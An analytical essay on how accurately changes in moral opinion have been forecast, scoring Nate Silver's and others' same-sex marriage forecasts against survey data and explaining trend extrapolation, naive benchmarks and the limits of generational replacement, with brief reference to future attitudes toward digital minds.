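# How well have changes in moral opinion been forecast, and what follows for attitudes toward digital minds

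## What counts as a forecast of moral opinion, and how one is scored

Moral opinion is the share of a population that gives a certain answer to a survey question about what is right, what is permissible, or what people owe to someone. People have often tried to forecast how fast and in which direction it will change, and the two standard examples are same-sex marriage and vegetarianism. Many scholars did not expect Americans to accept same-sex marriage soon and, as Rosenfeld recalls in *Moving a Mountain* (2017), thought that pushing for it would probably backfire. Opinion on it then changed more, and faster, than on any other question he could find in two large American survey series. By contrast, people kept expecting vegetarianism to spread, but surveys have shown hardly any increase.

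To judge how well people forecast moral change, we need to know what they predicted, how far off they were, and whether a much simpler method would have done better. Until we know this, we can't safely conclude from same-sex marriage that moral change comes faster than forecasters expect, or from vegetarianism that it comes more slowly or not at all.

### What a forecast can be about

A forecast of moral opinion can be about a survey share, the result of a vote, what people do, or what the law allows. These often differ. In 2008, according to Rosenfeld, 39 percent of American adults favoured legalising same-sex marriage, but its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, and only two states allowed it. If someone had forecast in 1998 that about 40 percent of Americans would be in favour ten years later, they would have been almost exactly right about the survey share.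 Their forecast would look wildly optimistic if it were scored against the referendums, and even more so against the law, although it predicted neither.

The law then overtook opinion. FiveThirtyEight's *Change Doesn't Usually Come This Fast* (2015) noted that four years earlier only 5 percent of Americans had lived in a state where same-sex marriage was legal. The Supreme Court's ruling that June raised the share to 100 percent, while polls at the time put support at almost 60 percent. Because law and opinion moved so differently, it matters which one the doubters had in mind. Gerald Rosenberg, one of the scholars Rosenfeld names, argued in 2008 that courts would be unable to bring about social change on same-sex marriage. Even if that claim about the power of courts was badly wrong, it doesn't show how well Rosenberg would have predicted the level of support in a survey.

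Law can lag behind opinion too. In *Here's How 9 Predictions About Gay Marriage Turned Out*, the journalist Jonathan Rauch looked back in 2015 on two decades of his own forecasts. He had assumed that laws against discrimination by employers and landlords would arrive well before same-sex marriage because they were less controversial. They were less controversial, but most states still lacked them. Behaviour can also differ from stated opinion, since someone can tell a pollster that killing animals for food is wrong and still eat meat.

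Even two survey shares may not be comparable, because the questions can differ. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* reports two polls on same-sex marriage from 2013. Pew Research Center found 49 percent of Americans in favour of letting gay and lesbian couples marry, on a question that offered degrees of favouring and opposing. A Washington Post/ABC News poll asked whether it should be legal or illegal, and 58 percent said legal. A forecast that half the country would support same-sex marriage by 2013 would be off by one point on Pew's question and by eight on the other. To be scored, a forecast therefore needs to specify the survey question as well as the share and the date.

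The thing people are judging may also change while the question stays the same. Rosenfeld kept only questions that surveyors asked at least three times over at least ten years, partly to weed out such cases. In his example, the share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of the Vietnam War rose from 22.5 to 56.9 percent between 1964 and 1972, but the war itself changed in those years.

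Questions about digital minds are likely to have the same problem. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, and people dispute whether any exists. Asking whether it would be wrong to mistreat a conscious chatbot measures moral opinion in the sense above, while asking whether a chatbot is conscious measures only a belief about the chatbot. The two are hard to separate in practice. If the share of people who want protection for such systems goes up, people may have changed their morals or their beliefs about what machines can feel, or they may be thinking of different machines.

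### Wrong direction, wrong speed, wrong end point

A forecast may predict the share of people who will give a certain answer to a survey question whose wording stays fixed. It can get the direction wrong, if the share moves the opposite way. It can get the speed wrong, if the share moves the right way but by much more or much less than predicted. It can also get the end point wrong, if it does well for years and then misses a plateau or a reversal.

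Speed has a simple score:

$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{\text{forecast change}}{\text{actual change}}$$

In an invented case, 30 percent of people accept a practice today and 50 percent accept it ten years later, a rise of 20 points. A forecast of 36 percent predicted a rise of only 6 points. The ratio of predicted to actual change is 6/20, or 0.3, so the predicted pace was less than a third of the real one. A forecast of 60 percent gives 30/20, or 1.5, which means the predicted pace was too fast. A forecast of 25 percent gives −5/20, or −0.25, and the minus sign means the forecast was wrong about the direction of change.

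The ratio has two weaknesses. First, it is unstable when opinion barely changes. If the share had gone from 30 to 31 percent, the forecast of 36 would score 6, but a survey reading one point higher or two points lower would change that score to 3 or −6. Where opinion barely moves, as with vegetarianism, the error in percentage points is a better guide. Second, the ratio depends on when it is computed, and a perfect score at one date doesn't rule out a poor one later. A forecaster who predicts a steady rise of 2 points a year from 30 percent might be exactly right after ten years, with a ratio of 1. If opinion then levels off and stands at 52 percent after twenty years, the forecast of 70 gives a ratio of 40/22, or about 1.8.

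Reversals happen in real data. Pew Research Center found that support for legalising marijuana in the United States rose from 12 percent in 1969 to 53 percent in 2015, but not steadily. Among Baby Boomers, the generation born from 1946 to 1964, support rose from 43 percent in 1973 to 47 percent in 1978, fell to 17 percent by 1990, and recovered to 50 percent by 2015. A forecaster in 1978 who extended the recent rise in a straight line would have expected about 57 percent of Boomers to be in favour by 1990, which was 40 points too high and in the wrong direction. The same forecaster would have been right about the direction by 2015, when support was above its 1978 level.

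Which error one chooses to score can decide the verdict. Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, asked Americans to estimate how many people had held various views in years decades apart, and concluded that the public does not know how far attitudes have shifted. On 49 of 51 attitudes the estimated change differed significantly from the real one. Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed those answers along with two other data sets and reached a much kinder conclusion. Perceived and actual change correlated at about 0.7 in each, and on average 70 percent of the people who guessed at any change got its direction right. They did tend to understate the very fastest changes, same-sex marriage among them. The disagreement is mostly about whether direction and rough order are enough, or whether the size has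 to be right as well. (Both papers concern change that has already happened, which Vartanova and colleagues themselves distinguish from forecasting.)

### Naive benchmarks

A five-point error may be good or bad, depending on how hard the series was to predict. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) note in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* that prediction is harder when large changes occur over the horizon, the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is for. One way to account for this difficulty is to compare a forecast's errors with those of another method on the same data, usually a naive benchmark, which is a forecast that requires no insight.

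The simplest forecast is "no change", meaning that the next survey will give the same result as the last. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, treat it as a serious competitor. If a series is a random walk, in which each new value equals the previous one plus a random step that averages zero, then no change is in theory the best forecast, and any method that appears to beat it does so by luck.

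A forecast of no change is often hard to beat, even though moral opinion is not in general a random walk. Rosenfeld reports that 48.9 percent of Americans in 1972 thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to legal abortion, compared with 43.9 percent in 2016. A no-change forecast over those 44 years would have missed by 5 points. The same method would have missed support for same-sex marriage by more than 47 points between 1988 and 2016.

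*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared researchers' predictions with three other benchmarks: the average of past values, a random walk, and a straight line through past data. When an opinion has been rising for decades, the past average is very easy to beat because it predicts a fall back to earlier levels, while the straight line is much harder. Reports that a forecaster "beat the benchmark" therefore mean little unless they name the benchmark.

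The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, turns the comparison into a single number. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it because the older measures could give infinite or undefined values on quite ordinary data. It takes the forecast's average error, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divides it by the average error that "same as last time" would have made on the past data:

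$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{average of } |\text{actual} - \text{forecast}|}{\text{average of } |\text{reading} - \text{previous reading}| \text{ in the past data}}$$

Suppose four yearly surveys put support at 40, 42, 41 and 44 percent. Someone who guessed "same as last time" each year would have been off by 2, 1 and 3 points, and the average of these errors, 2, is the denominator. A forecaster now predicts a rise of one point a year for the next four years, but support rises by two points a year.

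| Year | Actual | Forecast | Error | No change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 45 | 1 | 44 | 2 |
| 6 | 48 | 46 | 2 | 44 | 4 |
| 7 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 44 | 6 |
| 8 | 52 | 48 | 4 | 44 | 8 |
| Average | | | 2.5 | | 5 |

The forecaster's MASE is 2.5 divided by 2, or 1.25. This compares the forecaster's errors up to four years ahead with the naive method's errors one year ahead, so a value above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster did worse than the naive method would have over the same period. A no-change forecast over those four years has a MASE of 5 divided by 2, or 2.5, twice the forecaster's. The Forecasting Collaborative gives a similar caution about its own scores, because its denominators came from before the COVID-19 pandemic and its forecasts covered the pandemic's first year.

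Forecasts of moral opinion can span decades, and surveyors may wait years before repeating a question, so the direct comparison with no change over the same period is probably the more useful one. The speed ratio is still needed, because the forecaster in the table comfortably beat a no-change forecast but predicted that opinion would move only half as fast as it did (4 points rather than 8).

### Age, period and cohort

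Many forecasts start from a gap in opinion between young and old people. For example, 60 percent of people under 35 might accept a practice, compared with 30 percent of people over 65. How opinion will change depends on what causes the gap.

A gap in opinion between young and old may be an age effect, a difference that comes from being young or old and passes as people age. Pew gives voting as an example, since young adults vote less than older ones but vote more as they age. If the gap is an age effect, today's young will come to think like today's old, and the average need not move. The gap may instead be a cohort effect, a lasting influence of the times in which a cohort, or group of people born in the same years, grew up. The Great Depression, for example, left many Americans strong Democrats for decades. If the gap is a cohort effect, the average will move toward the views of the young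 as older people die and younger people become adults. A period effect is a change that moves all ages at about the same time, like the fall in trust in government that followed Vietnam and Watergate. A gap between young and old does not help predict when a period effect will occur.

Real changes in opinion mix these effects. Pew found that younger generations entered adulthood more favourable to same-sex marriage and stayed so, which is a cohort effect, and that every generation also grew more favourable between 2005 and 2015, which is a period effect. Boomers' turn against marijuana in the 1980s seems to have been a period effect rather than a result of reaching middle age. Only 21 percent of Generation X, the next generation, supported legalisation in 1990, when its oldest members were in their early to mid-twenties.

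A single survey cannot separate age, period and cohort effects, and even a long series of surveys cannot do so by arithmetic alone. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* explains that anyone who was 50 in 2016 was born around 1966, so any two of age, survey year and birth year determine the third. Statisticians get around this with modelling assumptions, which may not hold. A forecast based on young people thinking differently therefore depends on an assumption about which effect is at work, even if the forecaster is unaware of it.

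### Why two famous cases are not a sample

Same-sex marriage and vegetarianism are famous cases because the outcomes surprised people, so they are poor evidence about how accurate forecasts of moral opinion are in general. If ninety out of a hundred forecasts came out within a few points, but writers retold only the ten that went badly, every forecast people remembered would be a failure, though the true failure rate was one in ten. A prediction in 1972 that American opinion on abortion for poor women would be much the same in 2016 would have been about right, but people don't discuss that case.

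Many remembered predictions were also too vague to score. Rauch counts three of his nine predictions as wrong, three as right and three as undecided, but none of the nine includes a survey share or a figure. He predicted that gay marriage "will take decades, if it ever happens at all", and now says he was wrong by an order of magnitude. He first argued for gay marriage in print in January 1996, and it became legal nationwide in June 2015, nineteen years later, so "decades" was nearly right if taken literally. He evidently had a much longer period in mind, but only he knows how long, and knowing the outcome may have changed his memory of it.

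Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as having been likely all along. In 1995 Rauch's father begged him not to write in favour of same-sex marriage, because the idea seemed so outlandish that it would end his career. In 2015 a well-connected social conservative told him that everyone had been able to see the battle was over, whatever the Court decided. That may have been true by then. But explaining a known result is easier than predicting an unknown one because, as the Forecasting Collaborative points out, people looking back also know what else happened along the way. "Predictions" of the past therefore mostly test people's explanations.

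*Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) includes setting the criteria in advance and obtaining a large sample of forecast errors among the commonly accepted principles for testing forecasting methods. Two anecdotes picked out after the event satisfy neither principle. Some forecasts of moral opinion can be tested properly, though. A post on Good Authority, a political science site, calculated that support for same-sex marriage would reach just over 56 percent by 2016 if it followed a steady linear trend, and argued that an accelerating trend fitted the polls better. This provides a quantity to measure, a predicted value, a date and a rival forecast for comparison.

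## Extending the trend line: forecasts of support for same-sex marriage

Trend extrapolation forecasts by extending the past rate of change, as a straight line or a curve. The Good Authority post did this with national polls, and its straight-line forecast for 2016 was just over 56 percent support for same-sex marriage. That was two to five points too low. Support that year was 58 percent in the Public Religion Research Institute's *American Values Atlas 2016* (2025), a survey of about 40,000 people, and 61 percent in the series in Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025).

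Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight, made forecasts that were easier to get wrong because they covered every state and gave dates. He published versions in 2009, 2011 and 2013, early enough for votes and surveys to test them.

### A date for every state

In April 2009 Silver used the results of 30 votes on amending state constitutions to ban same-sex marriage to build a formula for predicting such votes. According to Box Turtle Bulletin (2009), a gay rights blog, the formula used the year of the vote, the share of adults in the state who told Gallup that religion was an important part of their daily lives, and the share of white evangelicals in the state. The religious figures accounted for differences between states, while support for bans fell by about two points a year in all of them.

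If support for a ban falls two points a year, the date when bans start to fail in a state depends on how far support is above 50 percent. In a hypothetical state where 60 percent would vote for a ban in 2009, support takes five years to fall to half, so bans start to fail in 2014. Silver's date for California was 2010, and his date for Mississippi, the last state, was 2024. The Mississippi date implies that about 80 percent of voters there would have backed a ban in 2009, since support would fall 30 points in fifteen years. One of the blog's readers, a Mississippian, thought 2024 was "terribly optimistic". Another expected legalisation to take a couple of generations.

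The first test came that November in Maine, where a referendum asked voters whether to repeal a same-sex marriage law the governor had signed. The Advocate (2009) reported that Silver had given the law a 70 percent chance of surviving. Fifty-three percent voted to repeal it. Forecasts made with 70 percent confidence should be wrong three times in ten, as Silver more or less pointed out, so one miss is weak evidence against the model.

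Silver still looked for causes. One possibility was that people were hiding their opposition from pollsters. This is called the Bradley effect, after Tom Bradley, the African-American mayor of Los Angeles who did well in the polls for governor of California in 1982 but lost. In remarks that Queerty quoted, Silver also wondered whether it mattered that Maine is secular but rural, and whether opponents of same-sex marriage were more motivated to vote in an off-year. A month later, Queerty (2009) reported, he suggested it might also matter that every earlier vote had concerned a state constitution, while Maine's only vetoed a law.

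Any of these could be right. Polls at the time did seem to overstate support for same-sex marriage. Michel (2013) notes that six polls in California between May and October 2008 found opposition to a ban that then passed by 52 to 48, and that a 2010 paper from New York University on 32 ballot measures supported Silver's suspicion. But the only survey question in Silver's formula was about religion, so hidden opposition would explain the polls' errors better than the formula's. With only about thirty votes to learn from, a forecaster can also find a new variable to explain away almost any error.

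A better test is to count all six statewide votes on same-sex marriage held between the publication of Silver's 2009 model and the end of 2012. Daily Kos' *Gay marriage* (2013) lists the model's date for each state. The dates were right for four of the votes: Maine, Maryland and Washington, where same-sex marriage won in 2012, and North Carolina, where it lost. They were wrong for Maine in 2009, and a year late for Minnesota, where voters rejected a ban in 2012 and the model's date was 2013. A naive forecast that same-sex marriage would always lose, as it had in almost every earlier vote, would have been right twice.

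### Steady or accelerating

Silver soon had reason to doubt the assumption that support would rise by two points every year. In 2010 CNN published the first poll in which a majority favoured legal same-sex marriage. The Society Pages, which reproduced Silver's graph of the polls, reported that support had risen 4 points in the previous 16 months, or 3 points a year.

In 2011 Silver therefore published two versions of his model, a linear one in which support grows at a constant rate and an accelerated one in which it grows faster over time. Melloy, in *Analyst*, describes the data as 34 ballot measures to limit same-sex marriage, of which 33 had passed. Silver used polls only to set the pace of the accelerated version. His estimates of how many states would pass a ban if all fifty voted in 2012 ranged from 36, for a ban on same-sex marriage alone under the linear version, to 15, for a ban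 that also covered civil unions under the accelerated version. Part of the gap came from the difference between the bans, since voters had been less willing to pass the broader ones.

Five states voted on same-sex marriage in 2012. Box Turtle Bulletin (2013) quotes Silver's own comparison of his forecasts with the results. On average, 50.1 percent voted on the side of same-sex marriage. The linear version of his forecast had predicted 48.8 percent, which was 1.3 points too low, and the accelerated version had predicted 53.6 percent, which was 3.5 points too high.

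This is a good result for the straight line, but the average makes it look more accurate than it was. Both versions were too low in Maryland and Minnesota and too high in Maine, North Carolina and Washington, so the errors partly cancelled. A different pace wouldn't have fixed this, since assuming faster change would have improved the forecasts in two states and worsened them in three. The horizon was also only a year or so, too short for a straight line and a gentle curve to give very different forecasts.

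Silver took the result as a reason to keep extending the trend line. By March 2013 he thought support had risen fairly steadily since about 2004, and for his new state model he assumed it would rise another 1.5 percentage points a year (quoted in Miller 2013, *Projecting the future*). The vote for same-sex marriage in Maine had grown at that rate, from 47 percent in 2009 to 51.5 percent in 2012, although the questions differed somewhat.

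On these assumptions, voters in 32 states would approve same-sex marriage by 2016, and voters in 44 states, including Texas and Oklahoma, would do so by 2020. A blog post, *The Future of Marriage Equality* (2013), compared the new model's values for 2012 with the results of four votes that year. The values were too high by 2.6 points in Maryland, 2.0 in Washington and 1.1 in Minnesota, and too low by 0.4 in Maine. These errors are small, but Silver published the values four months after the votes, so the errors measure how well the model fitted past results.

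### Scoring the forecasts for 2016 and 2020

The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2015 took same-sex marriage off most ballots, so Silver's forecasts of how states would vote never got a proper test. PRRI's state surveys are the nearest substitute for those votes. Joe.My.God.'s *Majorities In 44 States Now Back Same-Sex Marriage* (2018) quotes PRRI as finding majority support in 30 states in 2014 and in 44 in 2017. If the number of states rose in step with national support, about 38 had majorities in 2016, while Silver had forecast 32. For 2020, the wiki article *Public opinion of same-sex marriage in the United States* gives PRRI's count as 46, while Silver had forecast 44.

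By this measure, the forecast was about six states too low after three years and two too low after seven. Silver's model had 20 states in favour in 2012, so a forecast of no change would have done far worse, missing by about 18 states in 2016 and by 26 in 2020.

Silver's 2009 dates for each state also hold up. By 2017, 39 states had passed their dates, and PRRI found majority support for same-sex marriage in all of them except West Virginia, at 48 percent. Of the 11 states with later dates, five still lacked a majority (Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee, Louisiana and North Carolina), while six had reached one early. Silver's formula was therefore right about 43 of the 50 states eight years ahead, whereas assuming no change after 2009 would have been right about 17. It was good at identifying which states would be last to reach a majority, but its dates were a little late.

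There are reasons not to take these counts too literally. Silver expected same-sex marriage to do slightly worse in a vote than in a survey, so his 32 states for 2016 may have been closer to the truth than the surveys suggest. State samples are also small. Equaldex's *Support for same-sex marriage (US)* gives PRRI's 2020 sample as 22,612 people, or about 450 per state on average, and shows Alaska at 93 percent. In 2025 PRRI had Alaska at 71 percent. That 22-point difference is probably due more to sampling error than to a change in opinion.

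Some of the growth in support between 2017 and 2021 probably came from how PRRI collected the answers, which matters when a forecast is right or wrong by a couple of states. In PRRI's report on 2017, *Emerging Consensus on LGBT Issues*, 61 percent of Americans favoured same-sex marriage and 30 percent opposed it. In PRRI's 2021 figures, 68 percent were in favour and 30 percent were still opposed. The share giving no answer had fallen from 9 percent to 2 percent, and PRRI's tables had replaced a column for "don't know" and refusals with one for people who skipped the question. In West Virginia, support rose from 48 to 56 percent while opposition went from 45 to 44.

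The slowest states caught up with Silver's forecasts but had fallen behind again by 2025. In PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), only Mississippi, at 47 percent, and Arkansas, at 50, lacked majority support for same-sex marriage, though Silver's dates for them were 2024 and 2022. The sceptical Mississippian had reason to doubt the forecast for that state.

The Williams Institute, a research centre at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, extrapolated the trend over a much shorter period. *Trends in Public Support for Marriage for Same-Sex Couples by State* (April 2015) combined several national surveys to estimate support in each state. Support had grown by an average of 2.6 percent a year since 2004 and by 6.2 percent a year since 2012. If these trends continued, support would be at least 40 percent in every state by 2016.

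This was a bold forecast for the Deep South. In 2014 PRRI had found only 32 percent in favour in Mississippi and Alabama, so both needed to gain 8 points in two years. By 2017 they had reached 42 and 41 percent, a gain of 10 and 9 points in three years. The forecast was either just right or about a year early. (States with the lowest readings in one survey tend to rise in the next whatever happens to opinion, because some of them were low by chance.)

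The two growth rates can also be used to test how much weight to give recent rapid growth. If they are read as percentage points and applied to PRRI's national figure of 54 percent in 2014, the rate since 2004 gives 59 percent for 2016, and the rate since 2012 gives 66 percent. PRRI found 58 percent, so a forecast based on the rate since 2012 would have been 8 points too high.

### Who underpredicted the speed

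The pessimists about same-sex marriage mostly did not predict how fast support would grow, so their forecasts can't be used to test the claim, often made, that acceptance came faster than anyone predicted. Neither the warning that the campaign would backfire nor Rosenberg's claim about courts included a rate to compare with the actual one. Still, it seems fair to say that the scholars who made them did not expect 60 percent support by 2016.

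The Williams Institute found that support for same-sex marriage had recently grown fastest mainly in states that recognised it, and that faster growth had followed recognition. This counts against the claim that legal victories would cause a general backlash, which should have made support in those states stall or fall. It doesn't prove that the law changed minds, because those states may have differed from the others in ways that would have made support grow faster anyway.

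On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling in 2015, Silver wrote for FiveThirtyEight that his forecasts of 2009, 2011 and 2012, which "once seemed remarkably optimistic", now seemed "too conservative". He wrote that support had been rising by about 2.5 percentage points a year since 2004. In 2013 he had assumed a rise of 1.5 points a year, which gives a speed ratio of 0.6 (1.5 divided by 2.5).

But 2.5 points a year is at the high end of what surveys found. In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey that Silver used in the same article, support rose much faster than in Gallup's polls or those reported in Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013).

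| Survey | Period | Support (%) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 2004–2014 | 31 to 57 | 2.6 |
| PRRI | 2014–2020 | 54 to 67 | 2.2 |
| Pew Research Center | 2003–2013 | 33 to 49 | 1.6 |
| Gallup | 2004–2016 | 42 to 61 | 1.6 |

The estimate of 1.5 points a year was almost exactly right by either Gallup's or Pew's polling. Silver seems too hard on himself, and he also leaves out Maine in 2009, where his forecast was too optimistic.

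Whether the forecast looks too slow or too fast also depends on the horizon. PRRI measured support at 54 percent in 2014. A rise of 1.5 points a year from there comes to 9 points by 2020, but support actually rose 13 points, so the forecast was too slow, with a speed ratio of 0.7. By 2025 the same forecast comes to 16.5 points, but PRRI's figure had slipped back to 65 percent, only 11 points above its 2014 level. Over that period the forecast was too fast, with a speed ratio of 1.5.

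### After the peak

Gallup has asked about same-sex marriage since 1996, when 27 percent of Americans thought it should be legal. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support peaked at 71 percent in 2022 and 2023. By May 2026 it had fallen to 65 percent.

By 2022, support for same-sex marriage had risen 44 points in 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year, and a forecaster would have had little reason to doubt that the trend would continue. Extending it four more years adds about 7 points and gives a forecast of 78 percent for 2026, which is 13 points above the actual figure of 65 percent. A forecast of no change from 2022 gives 71 percent, which is 6 points too high.

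One objection is that nobody should expect a straight line to go on, since support can't pass 100 percent and some people will never come round. The usual remedy is an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off below a ceiling:

$$\text{support in year } t = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ sets how steep the curve is, and $t_0$ is the year when support reaches half the ceiling. The forecaster has to choose $K$. The table compares the straight line through Gallup's 1996 and 2022 readings with three curves through the same readings, each with a different ceiling.

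| Method | 2004 (actual 42) | 2016 (actual 61) | 2026 (actual 65) | Error in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 41 | 61 | 78 | 13 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 40 | 61 | 77 | 12 |
| S-curve, ceiling 80 | 43 | 65 | 74 | 9 |
| S-curve, ceiling 75 | 46 | 67 | 73 | 8 |
| No change since 2022 | | | 71 | 6 |

Adding a ceiling makes the forecast more accurate, and a lower ceiling improves it further. But the curves with low ceilings fit the earlier readings worse than the straight line did, so a forecaster choosing between them by fit in 2022 would have picked the straight line, which then did worst. S-curves of this kind also cannot fall, so even one with the right ceiling would have missed the later decline in support.

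In March 2013 a reader named Josh commented under Box Turtle Bulletin's post that in a "remarkably pessimistic scenario" support would level off at about 70 percent, because that was roughly the level among young people. Support peaked at 71 percent in Gallup's polls and 69 percent in PRRI's. Another commenter, under Miller's post, guessed that the ceiling might be 75 or 80 percent and added "who knows". Josh's figure was close, but when enough people guess, someone will be close by chance, and he meant it as a lower limit.

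In a passage quoted in The Daily Beast's *Nate Silver Predicts Gay Marriage Will Have Majority Support in 44 States* (2013), the journalist Nate Cohn warned that support could level off once most people in groups other than evangelicals supported same-sex marriage, unless evangelicals began to shift faster. Support among white evangelical Protestants rose from 28 percent in 2014 (PRRI, 2025) to 43 percent in 2020 (Jones, Jackson and colleagues, *Despite Partisan Rancor, Americans Broadly Support LGBTQ Rights*, 2021), but had fallen to 37 percent by 2025. Cohn's warning looks more accurate now than it did in 2020, although he thought a plateau would leave bans in place in parts of the country and did not mention a decline.

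Silver had considered a reversal, and thought one might require a religious revival among the youngest generation. The decline in Gallup's polling is mostly among Republicans, whose support fell from 55 percent in 2021 and 2022 to 41 percent in 2025 and 37 percent in 2026. Support among Democrats was 87 percent, the same as in 2022, and support among independents fell six points to 67 percent.

The national decline seems fairly likely to be real, but the sharp fall among Republicans is somewhat less certain. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) gives the 2026 sample as 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points either way. The difference between two polls of that size has a margin of nearly 6 points, which a fall from 71 to 65 percent barely exceeds. However, PRRI's surveys are some twenty times larger and show a similar decline,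 from 69 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2025. Among Republicans, PRRI found 51 percent support in 2020 and 49 percent in 2025, when Gallup found 41 percent. Question wording may partly explain this gap, since Gallup asks whether same-sex marriages should carry the same rights as traditional ones, while PRRI asks about allowing same-sex couples to marry legally.

Gallup also asks whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, which is closer to a pure moral opinion, and the trend in those answers reversed more sharply. The share saying yes rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, fell to 64 percent within a year, and was 62 percent in 2026. Extending the line from 2001 to 2022 gives 77 percent for 2026, which is 15 points too high.

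How well extending the line worked depended on when the forecaster drew it and how far ahead it went. In the table, each line starts from Gallup's first reading in 1996 and runs through the reading for the year of the forecast.

| Forecast made in | For | Straight line | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2016 | 65 | 42 | 61 |
| 2004 | 2026 | 83 | 42 | 65 |
| 2016 | 2022 | 71 | 61 | 71 |
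| 2016 | 2026 | 78 | 61 | 65 |
| 2022 | 2026 | 78 | 71 | 65 |

The trend line drawn in 2004 was much more accurate for 2016 than a forecast of no change. For 2026 it was only slightly more accurate, and both forecasts were off by about 20 points. The trend line drawn in 2016 was exactly right through 2022, but by 2026 it was 13 points too high. A forecast of no change from 2016 was far too low for 2022 but only 4 points too low for 2026.

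Judging by PRRI's figures, drawing a separate line for each party to account for their different behavior would have produced one good forecast and two that were worse than the national one. Extending the change from 2015 to 2020 for another five years gives 86 percent support among Democrats in 2025, close to the actual 83. It gives 68 percent among Republicans and 86 percent among independents, but the actual figures were 49 and 69. Those two forecasts are 19 and 17 points too high, while the same method applied to the whole country is 16 points too high.

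A forecast that extends Gallup's trend line today depends on the starting year chosen. Extending the average change since 1996 gives about 70 percent support in 2030, while extending the change since 2022 gives 59 percent.

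## Generational replacement: what it can predict and how fast it can go

A trend line extends a past rate of change, whatever caused it. Some of the change usually comes from older people dying and younger people with different views becoming adults, which demographers call cohort replacement. The rest is intracohort change, in which people born in the same years change their minds.

Replacement is much the easier of the two to forecast. Almost everyone who will be an American adult in 2040 is already alive, and death rates change slowly. It is harder to know what those people will think. Forecasters who rely on replacement usually assume that people form a lasting outlook around the time they come of age. *Discourse of Generations* traces this idea to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who published it in 1928. The study drew on interviews with 65 college students in Illinois and 32 parents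 about same-sex marriage. The parents, who had come of age when American culture treated homosexuality as a mental illness or a deviant lifestyle, were more likely to see it as deviant behaviour. The students, who had reached adulthood after 1996, were more likely to see it as a collective identity.

### Splitting a change into two parts

The standard way to measure the two parts is a method that Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, describe how it works. The researcher pools many years of surveys and fits one equation to all the answers:

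$$\text{opinion} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{survey year} + b_2 \times \text{birth year}$$

Here $b_1$ is how much opinion moves per year among people with the same birth year, and $b_2$ is how much opinion differs, within a single survey, between people born one year apart. The two parts of the change are then:

$$\text{intracohort change} = b_1 \times (\text{last survey year} - \text{first survey year})$$

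$$\text{cohort replacement} = b_2 \times (\text{mean birth year in last survey} - \text{mean birth year in first survey})$$

In a hypothetical case, support for a practice rises by 0.5 points a year among people born in the same year, and each later year of birth adds 0.4 points. Two surveys are ten years apart, and the mean birth year of the adults in them rises from 1955 to 1963. (The mean birth year rises by less than ten years if people are living longer.) Intracohort change is 0.5 × 10, or 5 points. Replacement is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 points, which is 39 percent of the total change of 8.2 points.

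With real data, the two parts don't add up exactly to the observed change, because opinion never rises at a perfectly constant rate across birth years and calendar years.

### The speed limit

Replacement can only move an average so fast. Suppose a share $\tau$ of the adult population dies each year and an equal share comes of age. The average loses the opinions of the first group and gains those of the second, so:

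$$\text{change per year} = \tau \times (\text{support among those entering} - \text{support among those leaving})$$

If adult life lasts about 50 years, roughly one adult in 50 leaves each year, so $\tau$ is about 2 percent. With a 40-point gap between the people entering and the people leaving, replacement adds 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points a year. Firebaugh's formula gives the same answer, because a 40-point gap spread over 50 birth years is 0.8 points per birth year, and the mean birth year rises by one each year if the age structure stays the same.

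In the General Social Survey, support for same-sex marriage rose from 31 to 57 percent between 2004 and 2014, or 2.6 points a year. That is more than three times the limit on replacement for a 40-point gap. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who came of age had supported it, a turnover of 2 percent a year would have added only 2 points a year. Most of the rise must have come from people changing their minds.

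The actual gap was also well below 40 points. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that support in 2004 was 20 percent among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 and 45 percent among those born after 1980. That 25-point gap would limit change from generational replacement to 0.5 points a year.

Even the slower growth before 2004 was faster than this. Burge (2019), whose 2004 figure is slightly lower than the one above, reports that support in the same survey rose from 12.4 percent in 1988 to 29.6 percent in 2004, or 1.1 points a year. By 2018 it had reached two thirds. Adding a generous 0.8 points a year to the 29.6 percent would have given a forecast of 41 percent for 2018. The speed ratio is 0.3, so this forecast would have been more accurate than a forecast of no change, but still about 26 points too low.

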